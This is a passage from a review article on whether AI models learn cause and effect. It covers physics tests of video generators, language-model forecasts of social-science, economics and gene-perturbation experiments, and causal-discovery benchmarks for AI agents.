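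The errors in new conditions suggest that the models matched each scene to the nearest training case. In one experiment, every ball in training moved at a speed between 2.5 and 4, and half the videos were mirror images in which the ball moved the other way. When Kang and colleagues showed the model a slower ball, the ball in the generated video sometimes reversed direction after the third frame. In another experiment, training included red balls and blue squares but no red squares or blue balls. In all 1,400 test cases, the model turned a red square into a ball or a blue ball into a square.

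The second result is understandable because "objects keep their shape" and "red things are balls" fit that training data equally well, just as the two wiring plans fit the record of the lamps. Wider data would rule out the rule about red things. The speed errors are harder to justify. A statistician who had seen millions of balls, none slower than 2.5, might suspect that a slower one was a measurement error, but measurement errors here are only about 0.01.

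These were small models trained on toy worlds, and their predictions were much better when the new speeds lay in a narrow gap between speeds seen in training. The web covers so many speeds and objects that most everyday scenes may fall within such gaps. But newer models show related weaknesses. *CRONOS* (2026) changed only the camera angle, the scene, the kind of object or its appearance in simple events such as falls and collisions. Even the strongest openly available generators it tested struggled with these events, and their predictions became inconsistent after the changes.

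### Realism and physical accuracy

Motamed and colleagues used real experiments instead of simulations for their benchmark, Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and twice each. A generator receives the opening, either as a single frame or as up to three seconds of video, and must produce the next five seconds. Most of the score depends on how well the movement in the two videos overlaps:

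overlap = area where both videos show movement / area where at least one does.

One version of this measure ignores time and another compares the videos frame by frame. If a generated ball follows the right path but always lags slightly behind the real one, the video can score well on the first version and zero on the second. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the real one as well as a second take of the same experiment does.

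Of eight models in early 2025, VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most realistic. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time with Sora's, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy.

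Eight models are too few to show that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, because only a correlation above about 0.7 would have counted as significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots and moving the camera. Runway Gen 3 and VideoPoet ranked second and third for realism, and third and first for physics. The result shows that a realistic video can be physically wrong, but realism may still be some guide to physical accuracy.

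Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later audited the benchmark. Of its 198 test videos, 69 came with unclear or false descriptions, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They removed that movement from the reference videos, changed the scoring and rewrote the prompts to suit each model, for instance by specifying more clearly that the camera stays still. With the cleaned references and new scoring, six newer models scored as follows:

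| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Changing the prompts alone moved Wan 2.2 from first place to third. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement, which is unrelated to physics. Under the original rules, Sora 2's score also fell from 42.8 in October 2025, well above VideoPoet's 29.5, to 12.7 in April 2026. Video models seem to have improved since early 2025, but a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence of which has learned more physics.

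### Evidence that watching can be enough

The most striking results in favour of learning from passive video come from Veo 3, Google's 2025 video generator. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 62 kinds of task, giving it a picture and an instruction but no special training. Veo 3 found the edges of objects, edited images, removed things from a pile in an order that kept the rest standing, and animated floating, burning and air resistance. In a more systematic test, it had to move a red circle through a 5-by-5 maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes within ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier.

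Allowing ten attempts is generous, because if every maze were equally hard, a 14% chance of success per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of them. The evidence on physics is even weaker, because it consists of examples with 12 videos per task, and Wiedemer and colleagues left physics out of their systematic tests. A language model also rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo, so it may have produced some of the solutions. This is unlikely for the mazes, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. The study is good evidence that video models gain abilities they were not trained for, but it did not measure how often Veo predicts the result of a physical change.

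Another line of work borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, an earlier relative of V-JEPA 2 that also predicts abstract summaries instead of pixels. The study compared the model's prediction errors on pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing. The errors were significantly larger for the impossible videos on three sets of tests, although the model had been trained only to fill in hidden parts of natural videos. A model can therefore learn that objects persist without having that idea built in.

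This is evidence against the claim that passive data teach nothing about the physical world. But large errors on impossible events show only that the model has learned what normally happens, which is the first rung of the ladder of causation. Someone who had only watched billiards would notice if a ball vanished, but might not know where to hit one. A later opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), argues that video alone may not be enough even for intuitive physics.

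### Answering causal questions about video

Models that answer questions about video, rather than generate it, can be asked explicitly about interventions. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes CausalVQA, a set of questions about real videos. The questions cover what will happen next, what would happen under some condition, what would have happened if something had been different, and how to reach a goal. The best models of 2025 did much worse than people, especially at anticipating events and answering hypothetical questions.

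Newer tests show the same difficulty. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) pairs more than 3,000 questions about images and video with causal graphs drawn by experts, and finds that models often give plausible but wrong answers. Fine-tuning the models to reason in line with the graphs improved their accuracy. *CaST-Bench* (2026) requires models to find several clues in a video and link them into a causal chain. Models answered more accurately when their reasoning included an accurate chain. Both findings suggest that some errors come from failing to pick out the relevant events rather than from lacking causal knowledge.

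These systems include a language model, so they may answer correctly without relying much on the video. For example, a model can learn from text that a glass will probably break if it falls off a table. CausalVQA uses questions chosen to discourage such shortcuts, but a low score is still more informative than a high one.

### Plausible continuations and responses to actions

The distinction between observing and acting also applies to video, so a plausible continuation can still fail to show what a given action would cause. If a car is waiting at a junction, a gentle start and a fast one are both plausible, but someone planning a route needs the video to show the start they are considering.

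Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, tested whether video models represent physical cause and effect, using 319 pairs of prompts about driving and robot arms. The prompts in each pair start from the same real photograph and differ in one physical detail, such as "a gentle, slow-speed crawl forward" or a launch at maximum effort. Neither prompt mentions the result. This matters because an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt said so (*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the two videos showed different actions, diverged in a physically sensible way, kept the same background and ended with the right difference. It agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

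The last row of this table is a calculation for a model that ignores the change and returns the same video twice:

| Model | Different actions | Sensible divergence | Same background | Right difference in outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49.2% | 42.6% | 69.7% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0% | 40.1% | 70.5% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 41.7% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
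| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20.4% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| Same video twice | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Cai and colleagues rank models by their average score, but a model can score 25% without responding to anything. The four open models averaged 27.8%, barely above that. The outcome column is a better guide, and the best two models in that column produced the right difference almost half the time.

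Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs of videos in which each looks right alone but the difference between them is wrong. Such pairs are dangerous for a planner because nobody would notice the fault by watching either video alone. They are also fairly rare. Nine models and 319 pairs of prompts produced 2,871 pairs of videos. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 pairs, and the outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of those. Far more often, at least one video was already faulty, for instance because it didn't show the requested action.

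The models did best with changes that are easy to see. On average, the nine models got the outcome right for 40.4% of changes in force or degree, 14.2% of changes in surface friction and 7.4% of changes in an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to visual cues more than to hidden physical properties, since a light cup and a heavy one look the same in the first frame. The text specifies the difference, though, so the training data may also have included too few captions that mention friction or mass.

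Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 scenes in which one event sets off another, such as falling dominoes. They then deleted, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, and used a simulator to calculate the correct result. A good model should change the movements that depend on that object and keep the others. None of the nine open models they tested did either well. In some cases the video hardly changed after an important object was removed, and in others movements that should have stayed the same changed.

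Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt helped the models show the right events, raising their average score on questions about those events from 0.193 to 0.325. Overlap with the correct movement in space and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Chain reactions tend to score low on this measure because a small early difference can change everything after it, and even two real takes of the same Physics-IQ experiment overlap by only 0.535. But Li and colleagues also identified the first error in each of 90 videos, and in 84% of them it was an object failing to stay consistent or an expected event not happening. Most of these videos therefore went wrong too early to test whether the model passes effects correctly along a chain.

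Training on controlled interactions may improve this. *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) presents KineMask, a method that lets users set an object's initial velocity. After training on object interactions, the model generated a different final position for a moving object when the researchers removed the object in its path or replaced it with one of a different mass. These are selected examples, but they involve the kinds of change that the open models in the other two studies handled badly.

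### Video models inside a control loop

A robot can plan with a video model whose videos look poor, as long as they distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. Suppose the robot can push a cup left, where it stops safely, or right, where it falls off the table. One model produces blurred videos that always place the cup 5 cm too far to the left, but show it falling only after a push to the right. Another produces visually flawless videos in which the cup always stops safely. The robot should use the first model because it correctly predicts which push makes the cup fall.

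*World-in-World* (2025) tests world models by having an agent use them to plan. The agent proposes several plans, the model simulates the outcome of each, and the agent revises its plan and acts. The benchmark measures success on four tasks, and its results show large gaps between visual quality and task success. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap in a newer benchmark, WorldArena. The survey concludes that whether a model ranks options correctly is more informative than how accurately it predicts pixels.

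Small errors can add up over many simulated steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all 50 steps of a plan are right only 36% of the time. An agent that looks again after every step, as the robot using V-JEPA 2 did, can correct some of these errors, so its success also depends on how it plans and how often it checks.

Visual quality still has some value, because a model that loses track of the cup can't predict where the cup will land. *World-in-World* improved its agents' results by training their video generators on more data after pretraining and by using more computation for each decision.

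## Whether models can predict the results of experiments they have not seen

A randomised experiment measures P(Y | do(X = x)), so the most direct test of whether a model can predict the effects of actions is to ask it for the result of a real experiment it can't have read about. Researchers can then compare its prediction with the measured result, without having to decide whether the model's reasoning counts as causal. They have done this mainly in social science and cell biology, with very different results.

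### What a fair test needs

Suppose an ice cream company tests three adverts and finds that they raise the share of passers-by who buy ice cream by 1, 2 and 6 percentage points. If the company published these results before a model's training cutoff, the model may reproduce them from its training data instead of predicting them. A fair test therefore uses results published after the cutoff.

The score should also measure how accurately the model predicts the size of each effect. Suppose three adverts have effects of 1, 2 and 6 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 12. The model gets every direction right and its forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but its errors are as large as if it had forecast no effect for any advert. If an advert has to add 3 points to pay for itself, a company that trusted the forecast for the second advert would lose money.

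If 80% of published effects in a field are positive, a program that always answers "positive" will be right 80% of the time. A test therefore needs simple baselines, such as a forecast of no effect or the average effect in other studies. The measured effect is also uncertain. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, about half of whom buy, the difference between the groups' purchase rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so one such trial can't show whether a forecast of 1 point or 2 points was more accurate.

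### Survey experiments in the United States

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples. In a typical one, some participants read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans in each group, and took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data.

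The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and well-known open models also did well. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

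But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. As with the adverts, a forecast of exactly double the real effect is no closer to the truth than a forecast of no effect. Halving the forecasts would help, but nobody would know to divide by two without results from similar experiments. GPT-4's raw forecasts were therefore better for choosing which message to test than for deciding whether any message was worth its cost.

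These experiments also suit language models especially well, because the treatment is usually text and the outcome is an answer to a question. Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

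### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Field experiments measure what people do in everyday settings. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested language models on 276 field experiments, and the models predicted the results with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that accuracy was lower for studies of gender and for settings outside the West. Because the experiments had been published, the models may have memorized some of the results from their training data.

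A simulation can give answers that closely resemble real ones and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Judging a simulation by this resemblance, as people often do when no experiment is available for comparison, can therefore be misleading. Suppose 50% of people support a policy, and 55% do after reading a message. A simulation that gives 52% in both groups is within 3 points of each figure but misses the effect entirely. One that gives 70% and 75% predicts the effect exactly, even though it overestimates support by 20 points in both groups.

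Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a real experiment on 11 ways to influence climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' errors for individual answers were only 7% larger than those of two simple regressions, but their errors for treatment effects were about twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in the control group, the errors for treatment effects rose in 8 of 9 comparisons.

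The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The simulation apparently overstated how much people act on their beliefs.

### Two vaccination trials

Fine-tuning a model on data from the trial itself may not solve the problem. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. Four open models fine-tuned on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of −5, 8, 20 and 45 points.

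The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a pilot, a fifth of the trial's own sample. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) in percentage points:

| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on related studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
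| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| What sampling noise alone can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

In Sweden, the models fine-tuned on the pilot had small errors, but no smaller than those of a forecast of no effect. The last row shows that even someone who knew the true effects could have had an error of 3.5 points there. The trials were too small to distinguish a good forecast from a useless one, so they don't prove that the models learned nothing about the effects.

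What the models did learn is better evidence. In Ghana, they memorised which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates. In Sweden, they learned to predict who would get vaccinated from answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines, about as well as a simple regression on those answers. Learning this reduced the models' squared error for individuals by 15% to 17%, but they still estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points.

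Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a treatment effect of 5 points changes the average squared error for individuals by only about 0.002. Learning what the treatment does therefore barely reduces the error of a model trained to predict what each person will do, even when its training data come from a randomised experiment.

Qwen3 32B had the lowest error in Ghana, 1.1 points, but its training data may have included the published results. Training on results doesn't guarantee that a model can recall them. OLMo 2, another of the models, didn't reproduce the results of the Swedish trial, even though the trial appears in its training data.

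### Economics trials released in 2026

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that language models can forecast real effects. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked for numerical forecasts. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. The models had no web access, and the results became public only after the models' training data ended.

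The table shows the average squared error for 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. The last column shows the error after subtracting sampling noise for the 19 papers where this was possible.

| Forecast | Knowledge or training data end | Squared error | Without sampling noise |
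|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Once sampling noise is removed, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 62% lower than that of a forecast of no effect. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience. The newer models largely avoided GPT-4's exaggeration. For Astra and two recent Claude models, the line relating forecasts to results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal.

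Leaked results are unlikely to explain this. Opus 4.6's training data ended at least eight months before these papers came out, yet its error was only 6% larger than Astra's. Vivalt also excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in places such as conference abstracts.

The plans contain a lot of human knowledge, though. Economists usually test programmes they expect to work and measure outcomes they expect to change. Some plans include pilot results, although Vivalt's findings were similar when those papers were excluded. The baselines also don't include an economist who had read the same plan. The study therefore shows that the forecasts are informative, but not that the models understand the programmes better than the people who designed them.

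Vivalt's results are more encouraging than those of Batistoni and colleagues partly because the models were newer and much stronger. Vivalt's models also forecast each effect directly instead of simulating participants one at a time. The test covered 862 effects instead of eight, so it could detect skill that two small trials would have missed.

### The direction of economic effects

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on a simpler question, using 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each model read about the setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession, and predicted whether the study found a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no statistically significant one.

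The best models were right about 84% of the time. Memory seems to play a limited role, since accuracy did not fall consistently for papers published after the models' training data ended. A classifier that used only the words in each question got about 47% right, compared with 68% for the average language model.

Accuracy was only 19% when the study had found no significant effect. These results are hard to predict because significance depends on sample size as well as on the effect. Still, a government considering a subsidy needs a model that can predict when it probably won't work.

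Another test also gave the models the result of a related study from a different setting. In 124 of 415 cases, the two studies had reached different results. On these, the 19 models averaged 56% correct without the related study and 44% with it, so they tended to copy a finding to a setting where it didn't hold. This tendency is easy to miss in an overall score, because copying the related study's result every time would be right in 70% of all 415 cases. Not every model did this. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% of the conflicting cases right, while some of the weaker models in the average have only a few billion parameters. Three economists who answered a small sample of these questions got 47% of the conflicting ones right.

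### Predicting what happens when a gene is changed

The comparison is cleaner in cell biology, because researchers can change one gene at a time and measure the expression of thousands of others, which is the amount of RNA a cell makes from each gene. Foundation models such as scGPT and scFoundation learn from gene expression in millions of individual cells, most of them unaltered. Their developers hoped the models would learn how genes are related and could then predict the effect of a perturbation, an experiment that switches a gene on or off.

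Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). Their first task used data from human cancer cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

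One baseline always predicted no change. The other added up the two separate effects:

predicted expression = y<sub>A</sub> + y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>0</sub>,

where y<sub>A</sub> and y<sub>B</sub> are a gene's expression after boosting A or B alone, and y<sub>0</sub> is its expression in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If the expression of some gene is normally 5, and rises to 6 with A and to 7 with B, the forecast for both together is 8. This formula uses no data on pairs, but all seven networks had substantially larger errors.

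The formula cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. None of the networks found interactions better than the forecast of no change. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were even more rarely right. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes had been boosted.

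The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training experiments. The simplest baseline was the average result of all the other perturbations. No network consistently beat either this baseline or a slightly more complex linear model.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then kept the linear model but varied where its information about genes came from. Information from foundation models trained on ordinary cells helped only slightly more than random numbers. Information from perturbation experiments in another type of cell helped much more, and this version consistently beat every other method. Since the prediction method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the foundation models had lacked data from interventions. But researchers had already perturbed the same genes in the other cells, so the method was transferring the effects of known perturbations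 to a new type of cell rather than predicting the effects of perturbations nobody had tried.

### The dispute over measures

Other groups have found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of the drug company Pfizer beat the best neural networks with a simple baseline. *Systema* found that averages of past perturbations did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

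This had been harder to see partly because the networks were compared with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the networks, tested it on single-gene perturbations against an older network, a prediction of no change, and a model of how genes regulate one another, but not against the average outcome of other perturbations.

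That average can do well without any information about which gene was switched off. Suppose switching off any gene stresses the cell and lowers the expression of the same 50 genes. The average then captures most of the change. A network that also predicted the few changes specific to the switched-off gene would score only slightly better on a measure that covers 1,000 genes, although a drug developer might care only about those few changes.

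Some researchers have therefore proposed other measures, and foundation models do better on some of them. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled and recommends choosing measures that fit the intended use. That advice seems right, provided researchers choose the measure before they see which model performs best.

Developers have also begun to build models around perturbation data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that covers both chemical and genetic perturbations, which none of the models compared with it could do. The model's developers tested it against a standard regression method that used existing information about genes, which is harder to beat than a forecast of no change.

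### Old and new kinds of intervention

Training data may explain the results in both fields. Language models have read descriptions of thousands of experiments, including their results, and can forecast the results of similar new ones. Foundation models of cells learned mostly from unaltered cells, and their predictions barely improved on an average. This explanation is tentative because the two kinds of model also differ in size, design and task.

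Data from interventions are not enough by themselves, either. The networks for cells were fine-tuned on 162 perturbations and still did worse than a prediction made by adding two numbers. The related studies that Batistoni and colleagues used for fine-tuning contained 87,680 records but only eight experiments. To learn how an effect depends on the treatment, a model needs data on many different treatments, and more people or cells under the same few treatments are a poor substitute. A language model may have read about many more comparisons, as EconCausal alone draws on 2,595 papers.

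The evidence gives less reason to trust forecasts about new kinds of action, because models did worst where the usual pattern fails: when two factors interact, when an effect reverses in a new setting, or when an intervention does nothing. Vivalt's models gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, which provides some warning. But a range based on past experiments may be too narrow for an action unlike any of them.

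Testing whether models can predict the results of experiments they have not seen would require holding back whole kinds of intervention, not just recent results. In biology, researchers can leave every experiment on a group of genes out of the training data. For language models, sorting forecasts by how many similar trials existed before the training data ended would be easier. If accuracy is much lower for interventions with no close precedent, good average results mostly reflect what earlier experiments had already found.

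## Whether AI agents find causes by experiment and foresee the effects of their actions

In those forecasting tests, researchers had already chosen each experiment, and the model only had to predict its result. An agent working alone also has to decide what to try. If a greenhouse's yield has fallen and the agent can adjust 25 things, it has to find the ones that matter, combine them correctly and notice when a repair works. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated problems like this.

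### Repairing a system with a hidden fault

Each problem comes from a structural causal model of a system such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, in which a hidden cause has lowered the output. The agent reads a report that lists about 25 controls and 26 signals it can measure. Some controls act on the cause, while others relieve symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The names are realistic, but a program assigns the controls' roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses helps little.

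The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 new units, or analyse the results with code. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn, the agent sees only the report, the last result and its notes from the turn before, though its code can use all the data collected so far.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12.1 times a day, when 25.6 would be best. Irrigating too rarely causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with the yield, but only because all three depend on which planting a unit belongs to, which the agent can't see. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. An agent that changes only the irrigation and tries several frequencies can discover that irrigating 25.6 times a day raises a typical unit's yield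 from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

When the agent recommends a repair, a program simulates it on the hidden model and calculates

benefit = (output with the repair − output without it) / (output with the best repair − output without it).

A negative benefit counts as 0. For a typical unit in this greenhouse, a treatment that raised the yield to 900 would have a benefit of 210/350 = 0.6. A repair passes only if its benefit is at least 0.9, so it must use the right controls at roughly the right doses. The calculation uses the system's true output, but the agent sees a reported figure, which is misleading in some worlds.

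The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, such as dead tissue on the leaves, listing the misleading correlates, and stating whether raising each control that has an effect helps or harms. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

They tested 12 models on 54 worlds and ran the three leading models three times each. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in an average of 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models all stayed below 4%. Sol's three runs gave 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds, so a single run is an unreliable measure.

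The worlds have nine causal structures, each designed to defeat anyone who picks a repair from correlations without testing it. This table shows how often the repair passed, whether or not the explanation did:

| Structure | Why correlations mislead | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate of the output looks like its cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
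| Selection | The records leave out some units | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much do harm | 72% | 61% | 37% |
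| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-6 models attempted six worlds of each type three times, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Opus's figures come from a single run on 540 worlds, with 60 of each type.

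In worlds with competing causes, agents rarely recommended repairs for both causes, so they could make progress and still fail. If two separate faults each reduce a factory's output by 50 units a day, repairing one restores 50 units, but the benefit is only 0.5 because half the loss remains. Hidden-subtype worlds also contain a second cause, and in the three cases where Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups, it left that cause untreated.

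### Where investigations stop

Each intervention an agent runs is itself a possible repair, so Chen and colleagues could check whether the agent had tried one that works. The table shows how many investigations reached each milestone in a model's first run:

| Milestone | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
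|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested an effective control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 67% | 50% | 57% | 15% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 59% | 43% | 54% | 13% |
| Tried a working repair | 50% | 44% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Recommended a working repair | 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Also explained the fault | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

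Sol recommended slightly more working repairs than it had tried, because an agent can combine findings from separate experiments. Agents that tried a working repair then recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely misread a success.

The models failed at different stages. Llama 4 Maverick rarely tested an effective control. The GPT-6 models nearly always tested one in the helpful direction, but their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus often tested a control only in the harmful direction. In some worlds the correlation suggests that direction, so Opus may have relied too much on the correlation.

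### Causal errors, search and memory

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the milestones can't show whether a failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or search. Search alone is hard, since testing 25 controls one at a time in both directions would take 50 experiments, and testing every pair just once would take 300.

A short script without a language model did almost as well as the best agent. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It repaired about half of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. On all 540 worlds, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus. The script succeeds because it uses correlations only to choose which controls to test, then bases its recommendation on the results of those tests.

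A script with no knowledge of greenhouses can repair half of them, so a similar score is weak evidence that an agent understands causes. An agent that scores lower may understand causes well but search badly. The script had the advantage of keeping every result in memory, but it explained faults poorly and never repaired a world with competing causes or hidden subtypes.

Memory accounts for some of the agents' failures. When agents saw the whole conversation at every turn, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Opus repaired 52% of worlds instead of 39%, but its explanations did not improve, so its acceptance rate hardly changed. Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained little or nothing. Opus's acceptance rate did rise, from 17% to 30%, when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15.

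Agents do much better when someone else poses the causal question. In the benchmark's second suite, ACED-Query, an agent might have to work out which change would lead to earlier detection of a disease without causing more false alarms. It can request observations or experiments and has four turns to answer. On simple yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models were right at least 96% of the time with one or more agent designs. On harder questions, where the agent had to make a decision or find all the causes of something, the best design scored 94% with Opus and 90% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved almost none of the repair problems.

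The contrast suggests that deciding what to investigate is a large part of the difficulty, but the suites differ in other ways. ACED-Query has no continuous doses to adjust, and it allows only four turns, which puts agents that use them to write code at a disadvantage. Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 41% on the harder questions with the design that suited Gemini and Opus, but 77% with another. Some scores also overstate the agents' ability, because the correct answer to seven of the ten questions that ask for a list is an empty list, which rewards caution.

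Most of the GPT-6 models' failures seem more likely to come from poor search than from causal confusion, because the models usually find an effective control but then miss the right dose or the other control it needs. Opus's tests in the wrong direction look more like causal confusion. Telling agents in advance which controls are effective would help separate the two explanations, because the agents would then only have to search for doses and combinations.

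### People and models as experimenters

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared adults with language models on a simpler task in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Participants were given four objects, two of which were "nexioms", and a machine that only nexioms could switch on. Depending on the rule, the machine needed either one of the nexioms on it or both. Participants tested whatever combinations they liked, then named the nexioms and the rule. Psychologists have long used a version of this task, the blicket detector, with children.

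A fixed routine of eight tests, which places each object on the machine alone and then each set of three, always gives the answer. If one nexiom is enough to turn the machine on, the first four tests identify both. If both are needed, the machine stays off in the first four tests, and in the last four it stays off only when the object left out is a nexiom.

The table shows how often participants got both the nexioms and the rule right:

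| | Either nexiom is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
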